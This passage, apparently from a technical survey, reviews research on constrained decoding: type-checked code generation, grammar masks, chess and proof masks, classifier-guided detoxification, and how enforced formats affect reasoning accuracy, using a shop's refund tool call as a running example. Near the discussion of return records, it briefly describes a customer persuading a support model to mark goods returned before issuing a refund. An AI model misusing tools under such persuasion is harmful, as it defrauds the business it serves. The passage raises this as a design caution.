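Mündler and colleagues built a test for a large part of TypeScript, a widely used language with types. In one of their examples, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and the function `parseInt` expects a string. The table shows five ways to continue:

| Next text | Grammar | Types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | blocked | blocked | the bracket is still open |
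| `ber` | allowed | blocked | no variable is called `number` |
| `()` | allowed | blocked | a number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | allowed | blocked | the first argument is not a string |
| `.toString()` | allowed | allowed | the number becomes a string |

The system finds the last continuation by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. The operation `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and calling that function leads to "string". The system runs this search whenever the model has written part of an expression, and allows only characters that lie on a path to the required type. It tests tokens one at a time as the model draws them instead of computing a full mask, and this usually takes only a few attempts.

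Without any constraint, CodeLlama 34B chose `, 10)`, and the program didn't compile. Type errors like this one made up 94% of compilation errors across six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, and syntax errors made up the other 6%. Type constraints reduced compilation errors by more than half when the models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 62% or 63%. The gain averaged 37% when the task was to repair a program that didn't compile.

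### A larger comparison with the opposite result

Biagiola and colleagues tested the same system on the same six models and found that it made the programs worse. They used 159 short problems from the benchmark HumanEval. For each problem, each model generated ten programs with the constraint and ten without it at each of three temperatures, about 57,000 programs in total. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0.1 a model almost always picks its most likely token. Two of the models generated another 47,000 programs on a second benchmark, MBPP. Each program had a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

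The table gives the HumanEval results at temperature 0.1. A program is correct if it passes all its tests. The last column shows how often constrained generation reached one of the limits, which almost never happened without the constraint.

| Model | Correct, free | Correct, constrained | Compiles, free | Compiles, constrained | Reached a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 6.4% |
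| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% | 6.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 4.4% |

Unconstrained generation produced more correct programs than constrained generation in all 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. The constraint did help some weaker models write programs that compile, especially at high temperature. For CodeLlama at temperature 1.0, the share of programs that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, which removed almost half of the compilation failures, but the share of correct programs fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.4%.

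It is unclear why Mündler and colleagues measured a gain in correctness with the same system, but the newer study shows in detail how the constraint can do harm.

### How a strict checker misleads the model

The checker is too strict. It doesn't support calls to functions that the program defines later, programmer-defined types, imports, or type inference.

One HumanEval problem is to count the even and odd palindromes up to n. Without the constraint, the model calls a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down, which TypeScript permits. With the constraint, the model writes `is`, but the checker blocks the rest of the name because the function doesn't exist yet. The most likely remaining continuation is `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The model then defines a helper, `isN`, but never uses it. The program compiles but gives wrong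 answers. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it reached a limit.

Biagiola and colleagues measured this effect by the average negative log probability of a program's tokens, which is high if the model would rarely write the program on its own. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs scored significantly higher on 22% of the problems and significantly lower on 2%. The programs that reached a limit were the least likely. On problems that both methods solved, the scores were almost the same.

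For Qwen-2.5-32B, reaching a limit accounts for at most 3.5 of the 10 percentage points lost. The rest includes checker crashes and finished programs that were wrong, like the one with `isNaN`.

The shop's refund cap could fail in the same way, because its automaton accepts only whole dollars. When a model is about to refund 79.99, it writes `79`, but the automaton blocks the decimal point and the model has to close the call. The customer gets 79 dollars, and nothing in the call indicates that 99 cents are missing.

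### Changing the model or the checker

One remedy is to train the model to write programs the checker accepts. Biagiola and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the checker accepted a program and 0 if it didn't. They trained on the problems where the checker had accepted fewer than 10% of a model's programs, about a quarter of each benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Constrained, before | Constrained, after | Free, before | Free, after |
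|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, HumanEval | 32.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | 44.9% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, HumanEval | 72.3% | 77.6% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, MBPP | 70.1% | 76.3% | 79.5% | 80.1% |

For Qwen, training recovered about half of the loss on HumanEval and two thirds on MBPP. For Gemma on HumanEval, the gap nearly closed, but only because the model got worse without the constraint. The reward doesn't depend on whether a program is correct, so a program with a pointless call to `isNaN` gets the same reward as a good one. The test problems included the training problems, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

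The other remedy is a checker that accepts the whole language. To test this, Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, and wrote a complete grammar for it. They also made four stricter versions, each forbidding something optional. The model can still express the same data under all four. The table shows how often the output matched the reference file exactly, over ten runs of 100 tasks.

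| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| no comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| no dotted keys | 48.8% | 41.3% | 63.0% |
| no optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| no space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar greatly helped the smallest model but didn't help the largest, which rarely made syntax errors anyway. Forbidding comments or dotted keys (a shorthand such as `a.b = 1`) had almost no effect. But forbidding a single space before the equals sign ruined the output of the strongest model, which reached a limit in 97% of its attempts.

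The damage a rule can do therefore depends more on how often the unconstrained model would break it than on how much the rule affects meaning. A shop that fixes the layout of its refund call to limit the call's length should choose the layout its model already uses.

The complete grammar is too loose because it allows a file to define the same key twice, which TOML forbids. Of the 1,000 files that Qwen-2.5-32B wrote without a constraint, 102 were invalid, 66 of them because of conflicting keys. With the grammar, 6.6% were still invalid. Biagiola and colleagues recommend that developers start with a checker that is too strict and then extend it, because a loose one cannot guarantee valid output. But their results also support using a loose mask when a compiler is available to check the finished program. The compiler then provides the guarantee, and the mask blocks fewer valid programs.

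### Chess, proofs and stacked blocks

A mask can also enforce facts about a situation if software keeps an accurate model of it. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) applies this method to chess. A program tracks the board, lists the legal moves and allows only tokens that continue one of them. Checking whether unfinished text can still become a legal move is easy because the list is short.

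Nine open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, played against the chess program Stockfish. Without the mask, 897 of 900 games ended when the language model tried an illegal move, on average after about five moves. With the mask, no model made an illegal move in 900 games, but the models lost 898 games and drew two. The results show that legality contributes little to winning, but they are weak evidence of how well the models could play, because Ma and Hu tested only legality and gave the models no room to think before a move.

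The same method worked much better for logical proofs. The models had to prove that three pigeons can't fit into two holes if no two share a hole. Each step of such a proof combines two known statements into a new one. For example, "x or y" and "not x or z" together imply "y or z". Every model completed a correct proof every time with the mask, while none did in 50 attempts without it.

The task explains the difference from chess. Only finitely many new statements follow from the starting ones, and one of them is the contradiction that ends the proof. If the mask also forbids repetitions, even random steps eventually reach that contradiction. The approach becomes slow on harder proofs because the program has to list every possible next step. With four pigeons, Qwen2.5-7B generated 24.7 tokens per second in a proof of 126 statements, but 5.5 in one of 627. To make these proofs feasible, Ma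 and Hu had to allow only the shortest available statements.

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) develops a more general way to write such constraints, using answer-set grammars. These attach logical conditions to the rules of an ordinary grammar and add a list of background facts. One of the paper's tasks is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges blocks. The background facts might be that the red and green blocks are on the table, the blue block is on the red one, and the hand is empty. The rule for `pickup` requires an empty hand and a block that is on the table with nothing on top of it, so after `pickup` the mask allows only `green`. To compute the mask, the system keeps every partial parse of the text and uses a logic solver to find the tokens that extend at least one of them without breaking a condition.

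A plan can obey all these conditions and achieve nothing, for instance by picking up a block and putting it down again. SEM-CTRL therefore adds a tree search. The search tries many continuations, scores each plan by its estimated distance from the goal and explores the promising ones further. The table shows the share of 50 puzzles that two Llama models solved. In the middle column, the model wrote many plans and the system kept the one with the best score.

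| Model and mask | One plan | Best of many | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, no mask | 0% | 6% | 12% |
| 1B, grammar only | 0% | 6% | 38% |
| 1B, grammar and facts | 6% | 56% | 76% |
| 70B, no mask | 30% | 66% | 46% |
| 70B, grammar only | 30% | 66% | 62% |
| 70B, grammar and facts | 40% | 90% | 98% |

When the mask included the facts, every plan was valid, but a single plan from the small model solved only 6% of the puzzles. Most of the improvement came from combining the mask with some way of choosing among valid plans. Fine-tuning on example plans also helped. The small model then solved at most 16% of the puzzles without search, but with search it solved 88% and needed 13 attempts per puzzle instead of 71.

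On the full set of 600 puzzles, the 70B model with SEM-CTRL solved 96.8%, about as many as the reasoning models o4-mini (98.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (96.5%). Those models received only the prompt, while SEM-CTRL also used formal rules and a distance estimate from a conventional planning program. Checking the constraints took an average of 36 seconds per puzzle, and this time grows exponentially in the worst case.

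In all three tasks, the guarantee applies only to the software's model of the situation. If the list of facts has a block on the table when it is really under another block, every plan can pass the check and still fail.

### Rules that only a classifier can judge

For a rule such as "don't write anything toxic", nobody has a list of conditions that a solver could check. Developers instead train a classifier, usually a neural network, to estimate the probability that a complete text follows the rule. Compiling such a network into a circuit is impractical, because the problem is NP-hard even for a single artificial neuron. The remaining option is to estimate how the classifier will score the finished text and adjust the probability of each next token accordingly.

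*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* describes one such method. For each likely next token, a smaller model quickly drafts a continuation s, and the classifier scores it. The method then considers the local distribution around the draft, as pseudo-semantic loss does, and approximates the classifier by a straight line near s:

expected score ≈ score(s) + slope at s × (average embedding − embedding of s)

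An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text inside the network. The average embedding under the local distribution is easy to compute, so one call to the classifier gives an estimate for a whole neighborhood of texts.

Without the method, Llama 3.2 1B produced at least one toxic continuation in ten attempts for 37.25% of 400 test prompts. With the method, the rate fell to 0.25%, or a single prompt. Generating several continuations and keeping the one with the best score gave 2.75%. However, the same classifier steered the model and judged the results, so these figures mainly show that the method satisfies the classifier. Toxic text that the classifier mislabels as harmless counts as a success. When the method was used to produce toxic text instead, it did so for 93.75% of the prompts.

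Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, simplify the classifier until an exact calculation becomes possible. Their classifier gives every token v a weight w(v) between 0 and 1, and a text's score is the product of its tokens' weights. A hidden Markov model can then compute the expected score of the remaining text, with a recursion like the one for automata:

Eₜ(z) = Σ (over z′) p(z′ | z) × Σ (over v) p(v | z′) × w(v) × Eₜ₊₁(z′)

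Suppose the model has two tokens left to write, and insults have a weight of 0.2 and all other tokens a weight of 1. If the model writes "you", the HMM moves to a state in which an insult follows half the time, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. If the model writes "thanks", an insult follows 5% of the time and the expected score is 0.96. The method therefore lowers the probability of "you" relative to "thanks", although both words are harmless.

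With GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts that led to a toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective API, fell from 25.4% to 2.6%, and to 1.6% with a stricter setting. Generation took about 10% longer, and fitting the weights for a new attribute took around ten seconds. The calculation is exact only for the HMM and this simple classifier. The classifier multiplies weights and ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a threat from a sentence that reports one in the same words. Weng and colleagues found that neural classifiers predict toxicity scores more accurately, which confirms that individual words don't fully determine toxicity.

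Both methods make violations rarer but do not rule them out. A developer who needs a firm limit can run the classifier on each finished text and discard any that score badly. Every returned text will then have passed the classifier, but some may still break the rules because the classifier makes errors.

### "Only for returned goods"

To enforce the shop's second rule, the decoder needs the record of returns, just as it needs the list of block positions in Blocksworld. It would allow a refund call only if the order number appears in this record.

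A mask can enforce this digit by digit, but the result may be harmful. Suppose a customer has returned orders 4417 and 4420 and wants a refund for order 4416, which they haven't sent back. The model writes `441`, and the mask then allows only `7`. The call satisfies the constraint because order 4417 was returned, but it refunds the wrong order. The shop's software avoids this mistake if it first looks up order 4416, finds no return and blocks the refund action.

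Someone also has to decide what counts as a return. The record could mark an item as returned when the carrier scans the parcel, when it reaches the warehouse or when an employee has inspected the contents. A constraint based on the carrier's scan could allow a refund for an empty box, and one that waits for the inspection would delay refunds if the shop promises them on arrival. A language model can translate the rule into a formula, with the mixed results described earlier, but it can't determine what the shop meant by the rule. The record must also show which refunds the shop has already paid, or the same return could justify a second refund.

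Finally, the guarantee holds only if the model can't change the record. If the customer-service model also has a tool for marking goods as returned, a persuasive customer can get it to use that tool first. The refund call would then pass the check.

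## What constraints do to reasoning and accuracy

A refund call can pass every check and still refund the wrong amount, so it also matters whether a constraint makes the model's answers more or less accurate. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2024.

### The dispute of 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on math word problems and small logic tasks. Most of the models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML than in free text. JSON mode, in which the provider's software ensures well-formed JSON, usually did worst. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it answered before it had reasoned. On classification tasks, where a model only has to pick a label, JSON mode often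 matched or beat free text.

The company that makes Outlines disputed the finding. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool or schema or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts. With the mask, the model scored 78% on word problems, 77% on last letters and 44% on tracking shuffled objects, compared with 77%, 73% and 41% without it. The grading method also made a large difference. When Kurt rescored one set of the original free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a looser pattern.

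These results come from old models. On the last-letters task, Kurt separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, because both scores come from the same JSON prompt. Later studies make this comparison for more models and tasks.

### The effect of the mask on its own

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, under certain conditions. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write the answer, and the only correct answer is the token sequence y₁ … yₙ. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step t of this sequence. If the correct answer is valid, the mask never blocks any of its tokens and only rescales them:

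q(correct) = [p(y₁) / Z₁] × … × [p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) / Zₙ]

= p(correct) / (Z₁ × … × Zₙ)

≥ p(correct), because no Zₜ is greater than 1

In the token-by-token refund example, the allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.40, so the mask raised the probability of `80` from 0.30 to 0.75. If the mask blocks nothing at any step, every Zₜ is 1 and accuracy stays the same.

The result extends to several correct answers if all of them are valid, because the inequality holds for each one and therefore for their sum. It also holds when the system always takes the most likely token, because if that token is correct at every step, the mask leaves it in place.

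### Where the proof stops applying

The proof requires the constraint to allow every correct answer. The automaton that accepts only whole dollars violates this condition when the customer is owed 79.99, and so did the type checker that blocked calls to functions defined later in a program. Nguyen and colleagues violated it deliberately by asking models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" while the mask blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points across four models.

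The proof also depends on what counts as correct. Nguyen and colleagues count correct JSON inside a Markdown fence as wrong because it doesn't have the required format. Under this grading, when Gemma 2 9B had to answer GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in JSON, it scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. Only 0.2% of its unmasked replies parsed, so the mask fixed the format, not the arithmetic. If the shop's software removes fences before it reads a call, the fenced calls are correct too, and a mask that blocks them can lower accuracy.

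The last condition is that the reasoning text stays the same. When the model reasons inside the JSON object, the mask also restricts the reasoning. The inequality then holds for the whole output only if the constraint allows every line of reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Kurt's schema, for example, allowed at most 250 characters of reasoning, which is enough for four names but would cut off a long calculation.

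Even when all the conditions hold, masking can do worse than rejection sampling. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a model writes three random bits, and an output is valid if it contains exactly one 1. If the correct answer is 001, the model writes it with probability 1/8 without a constraint, 1/4 with masking and 1/3 with rejection sampling. Masking does best if the correct answer is 100, which the model then writes with probability 1/2, but only because masking's distortion happens to favor that string.

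### Answers without room to reason

A constraint can do much more damage if it leaves no room for reasoning. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential computation steps per token. It can solve problems that need more steps by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but a grammar that accepts only final answers prevents this.

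*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem. It shows that a model with a finite set of allowed outputs can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are true. The theorem applies, for example, when a grammar allows only "yes" or "no" and the model must answer in a single token whether a traveler can get from one city to another on a given list of one-way flights. This problem lies outside TC⁰ unless two complexity classes that most theorists consider different are equal.

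The remedy is to add one rule to the grammar:

Output → Reasoning, Answer

The answer must still satisfy the original grammar, but any amount of reasoning may come before it. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any program, some transformer can then run it one step per token, writing down the program's state as it goes.

This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, which compares answers that follow the same reasoning. The yes-or-no grammar rejects outputs that contain reasoning, so it excludes most of the ways the model would have reached the right answer.

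The CRANE theorem describes what happens as problems grow, so a given model might still be able to handle 20 flights in one token. The theorem also covers only grammars with finitely many outputs, which includes the shop's refund call if its layout is fixed and its order numbers have a maximum length. If the refund depends on adding up several items and subtracting a discount, a model that is allowed to write only the call has to do almost all of this arithmetic before it writes the first digit of the amount.

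CRANE leaves the model unconstrained until it writes an opening mark such as `<<`, then enforces the grammar until the closing mark. The table gives averages over nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which had to write formulas to solve math word problems.

| Method | Correct | Formula parses |
|---|---|---|
| answer only, no mask | 27.0% | 86.0% |
| answer only, mask | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| reasoning, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% |
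| reasoning, then mask (CRANE) | 36.7% | 93.7% |

The mask didn't lower average accuracy, whether or not models reasoned first. Models that reasoned first did better with or without the mask. CRANE's 5.1-point lead over unmasked reasoning is close to the 4.8-point rise in formulas that parse, so much of the lead may come from repaired syntax.

In a second task, translating arguments into formal logic, the grammar already allowed comments, so the models could reason in them. All three models tested scored higher with the ordinary mask than when reasoning without a mask. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 39.4% with the ordinary mask, 32.0% without a mask, and 46.3% with CRANE.

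### The cost of asking for a format

If the mask does little harm, something else must explain the losses that Tam and colleagues measured. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that the prompt accounts for most of the loss. They tested ten models on competition math, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles under three conditions: free text, a prompt that asks for a format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX), and the same prompt with a mask.

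Across six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was present even without the mask.

The extra 1.6 points don't contradict the proof, because Lee and colleagues counted right answers even when they broke the format. Only 55.7% of replies were valid without the mask, compared with 92.2% with it. A program that can read only valid replies would therefore have benefited greatly from the mask.

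The table shows each model's accuracy in free text and the change under the other two conditions, averaged over tasks, formats and three versions of the prompt. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the mask was available only for JSON.

| Model | Free text | Format in prompt | Format in prompt, and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
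| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

All six open models lost accuracy, and size alone doesn't explain how much, since Qwen3 32B lost almost as much as Qwen3 8B. Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt specified a format. The exception was GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four.

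GPT-5.4 nano is a different kind of exception, because it handled the JSON mask well but failed with the other grammars. With the XML mask, its accuracy on math fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect OpenAI trained the model mainly on JSON. Developers who need an unusual format should test the mask with the model they plan to use.

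The prompt likely lowers accuracy in part because models reason more briefly inside a format. Of about 110,000 structured replies, 71% were shorter than the free-text reply to the same question. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often when the length changed most, and the pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. This correlation may not be causal, because harder questions could affect both length and accuracy.

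Formatting also affected prose quality. When models had to write essays and other texts directly in LaTeX, an AI judge scored them 5 to 16 points lower, and removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference.

### How much the schema asks for

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested only prompts and provider settings, without a mask built from a schema. Fan's long JSON prompt required separate fields for the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. To separate the effect of format from that of the amount of content, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs.

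| Model | Step by step | Same content in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and that Sonnet has some to spare. Haiku's loss has a simpler cause. Replies could have at most 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0%, within five points of its step-by-step result. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit and hardly improved with a higher one, so its loss must have another cause, possibly competition for capacity.

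The result for Sonnet is also less certain than it looks. When Fan later repeated the JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores with simpler formats stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in the provider's system, but users can't check that through the closed interface.

Haiku 4.5 lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues, who asked for only two fields and allowed 8,192 tokens. Fan's results agree when the schema is small. Haiku scored 90.3% with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, compared with 86.0% for step-by-step text in the same series of tests. With the heavy schema, it scored 55.3%.

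GPT-4o scored 58.7% with a reasoning field and an answer field, but only 17.0% with the answer field alone. The CRANE theorem gives reason to expect such a drop. Haiku and GPT-4o mini lost little or nothing with the answer field alone, perhaps because a prompt, unlike a mask, doesn't stop a model from reasoning before it writes the JSON.

### Why the studies reach different results

The main studies vary different things and grade answers differently:

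| Study | What changes between conditions | Does a right answer in the wrong format count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | prompt, and in JSON mode also the decoder | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | first the prompt, then the mask | yes |
| Fan | the prompt or the provider's setting | yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | only the mask | no |

Nguyen and colleagues found that the mask either helped or made no difference, which was likely given their grading. Their experiments are still informative because they measure separately the gains from correct formatting and from ruling out impossible answers. The next table shows accuracy on the last-letter task. In the JSON columns, the model reasons inside the JSON object. In the others, it reasons in free text and then writes a short JSON answer. "Format" means that the mask enforces the JSON layout, and "length" means that it also requires exactly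 four letters.

| Model | JSON, no mask | JSON, format | JSON, format and length | Reasoning first, no mask | Reasoning first, format | Reasoning first, format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

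After free reasoning, enforcing the layout added almost nothing, because these models already laid out the short answer correctly. Requiring four letters helped more. In one case the model had listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the mask made it write "oyaa". Many of the other gains are less impressive, such as removing the spaces from "H E N E", which a line of ordinary code could do. The four-letter rule also gives the model information about the answer that the prompt doesn't state explicitly.

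Whether a model reasons inside JSON or in free text matters far more for some models than for others. Llama 3 8B almost always failed when it reasoned inside JSON, while Qwen3 8B did slightly better there than in free text. For Qwen3.5 27B, the largest model in these tests, the difference was 2.4 points with the full constraint. The failure of Llama 3 8B also depends on the prompt, since Kurt got 77% from it on the same task, in JSON and with a four-letter rule, after adding one worked example.

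Few of these results cover frontier models. The open models in these studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested are small, inexpensive versions. The best evidence is Fan's test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy was 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The model solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). On graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 4.0 points lower in JSON, which was also not significant. The loss was significant only when Fan pooled the two tests in an exploratory analysis. None of these studies measured how a token mask affects a frontier model's reasoning.

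### Reasoning first, format afterward

Most of the loss disappears when the model reasons before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2. In the other, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted reply, which helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. Adding a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. The two-call method sometimes scored well above free text, so part of its benefit may come from processing the question again. On writing tasks, the two-call method recovered only part of the loss, and the scratchpad didn't help reliably.

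With Fan's heavy schema, asking the models to think first and fill in the fields afterward also recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. With Opus 4.7, a thinking phase narrowed the gap on AIME from 5.3 points to 2.3.

Fan's most relevant result for a shop that uses tool calls comes from forcing the model to call a tool. GPT-4o mini then wrote only the call, with no reasoning, and its accuracy on the hard math problems fell from 60% to 10%. When the tool was optional, the model scored 57%, though it used the tool in only 8 of 100 cases. The shop should therefore let its model work out the refund in text or in a scratchpad before it writes the call.

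The guarantee depends on how the system switches from reasoning to the call. CRANE starts the mask only when the model writes the opening mark, so a model that omits the mark produces an unchecked answer. Nguyen and colleagues use a safer trigger from their earlier paper, *Thinking Before Constraining*. When the model tries to end its text, the system starts the mask instead of stopping, and the model must write the answer. A limit on the length of the reasoning prevents it from continuing forever. With this trigger, at least 99.6% of replies parsed for every model. A second call to the model, with a mask from the first token, avoids the switch altogether.

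Another option is to leave the format out of the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary mask then produces incoherent text, because it keeps blocking what the model would otherwise write. In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) use a hidden Markov model to steer toward the format in advance, as Ctrl-G does, but they train the hidden Markov model on replies to instructions. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, where the output of their system, DECO-G, only had to include the phrase "The final answer is".

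| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt asks for the phrase | 82.3% | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| prompt asks for JSON | 51.8% | 74.8% | 61.4% |
| prompt asks for JSON, mask | 75.7% | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Ctrl-G | 61.6% | 84.9% | 88.7% |
| DECO-G | 85.2% | 88.6% | 91.7% |

DECO-G did best with all three models, and every reply contained the phrase. But a fixed phrase is much easier to work into free text than a JSON object with several fields, so the comparison with the JSON rows is weak evidence about tool calls. The difference between DECO-G and Ctrl-G is more informative. With Llama, most or all of a gain of almost 24 points came from replacing an HMM trained on random text with one trained on replies to instructions.

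## Obeying the rule and the model's intent

A valid output can still differ from the model's intent. "Intent" can mean what the model would have written without the constraint, or it can mean the aim that training has given the model, which is the outcome its behavior tends to bring about across many situations, such as a satisfied customer. A mask can change what the model writes in one call without changing this aim.

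### Valid outputs with the wrong content

An invalid refund call at least produces an error message, while a constraint prevents the error but doesn't always correct the mistake behind it. Ray (2026) measured this in *The Constraint Tax*, using three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. In the other, the decoder enforced a small schema for the answer, which raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%.

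| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

A program reading these outputs gets almost the same number of right answers with or without enforcement. Without it, the program gets an error for 38.5% of the problems and can retry or ask a person. Enforcement removes that warning, and the share of valid outputs that are correct falls from about one in five to one in nine.

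The effect varied by model. SmolLM2, the largest of the three, became more accurate with the schema, which Ray attributes to its weak results when only the prompt asked for JSON. Qwen2.5-3B, which Ray tested separately, lost 15.3 percentage points. Some of the losses probably occurred because the models had no room to reason before answering, as in the experiments on reasoning and format.

Ray's calendar task is closer to the shop's refunds. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to write a call that schedules a meeting, including a date, a time and a duration. All 200 calls were valid in both conditions, but the share with the right content fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema. One call booked 180 minutes for a requested 30-minute meeting with Leo. All 104 wrong calls had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error.

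The schema itself can't explain this drop. It allows any duration of at least one minute, so 30 was always valid, and masking never lowers the probability of a valid output. All 200 calls made without a mask were valid, so the rule of three puts the rate of invalid calls at 1.5% or less. A mask for exactly this schema should therefore have changed at most about 1.5% of the calls.

The two conditions must therefore have differed in some other way. The engine may have enforced more than the schema requires, such as a fixed field order or fixed spacing. In the TOML experiment, banning one space was enough to ruin a strong model's output. The prompts or sampling settings may also have differed. Ray found that SmolLM2's accuracy under the same schema depended on which of two servers ran it, which suggests that software details matter too. A developer who switches on schema enforcement should compare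 the contents of the calls before and after, because a validator would have passed both versions of the calendar.

Other small models did better with a mask. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Masking made every output valid and raised the average content score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.77 to 0.99. Many of the original errors were values of the wrong type, such as a price written as `"$4.98"` where the schema required a number. With the mask, the model had to write a number, and it wrote the correct one.

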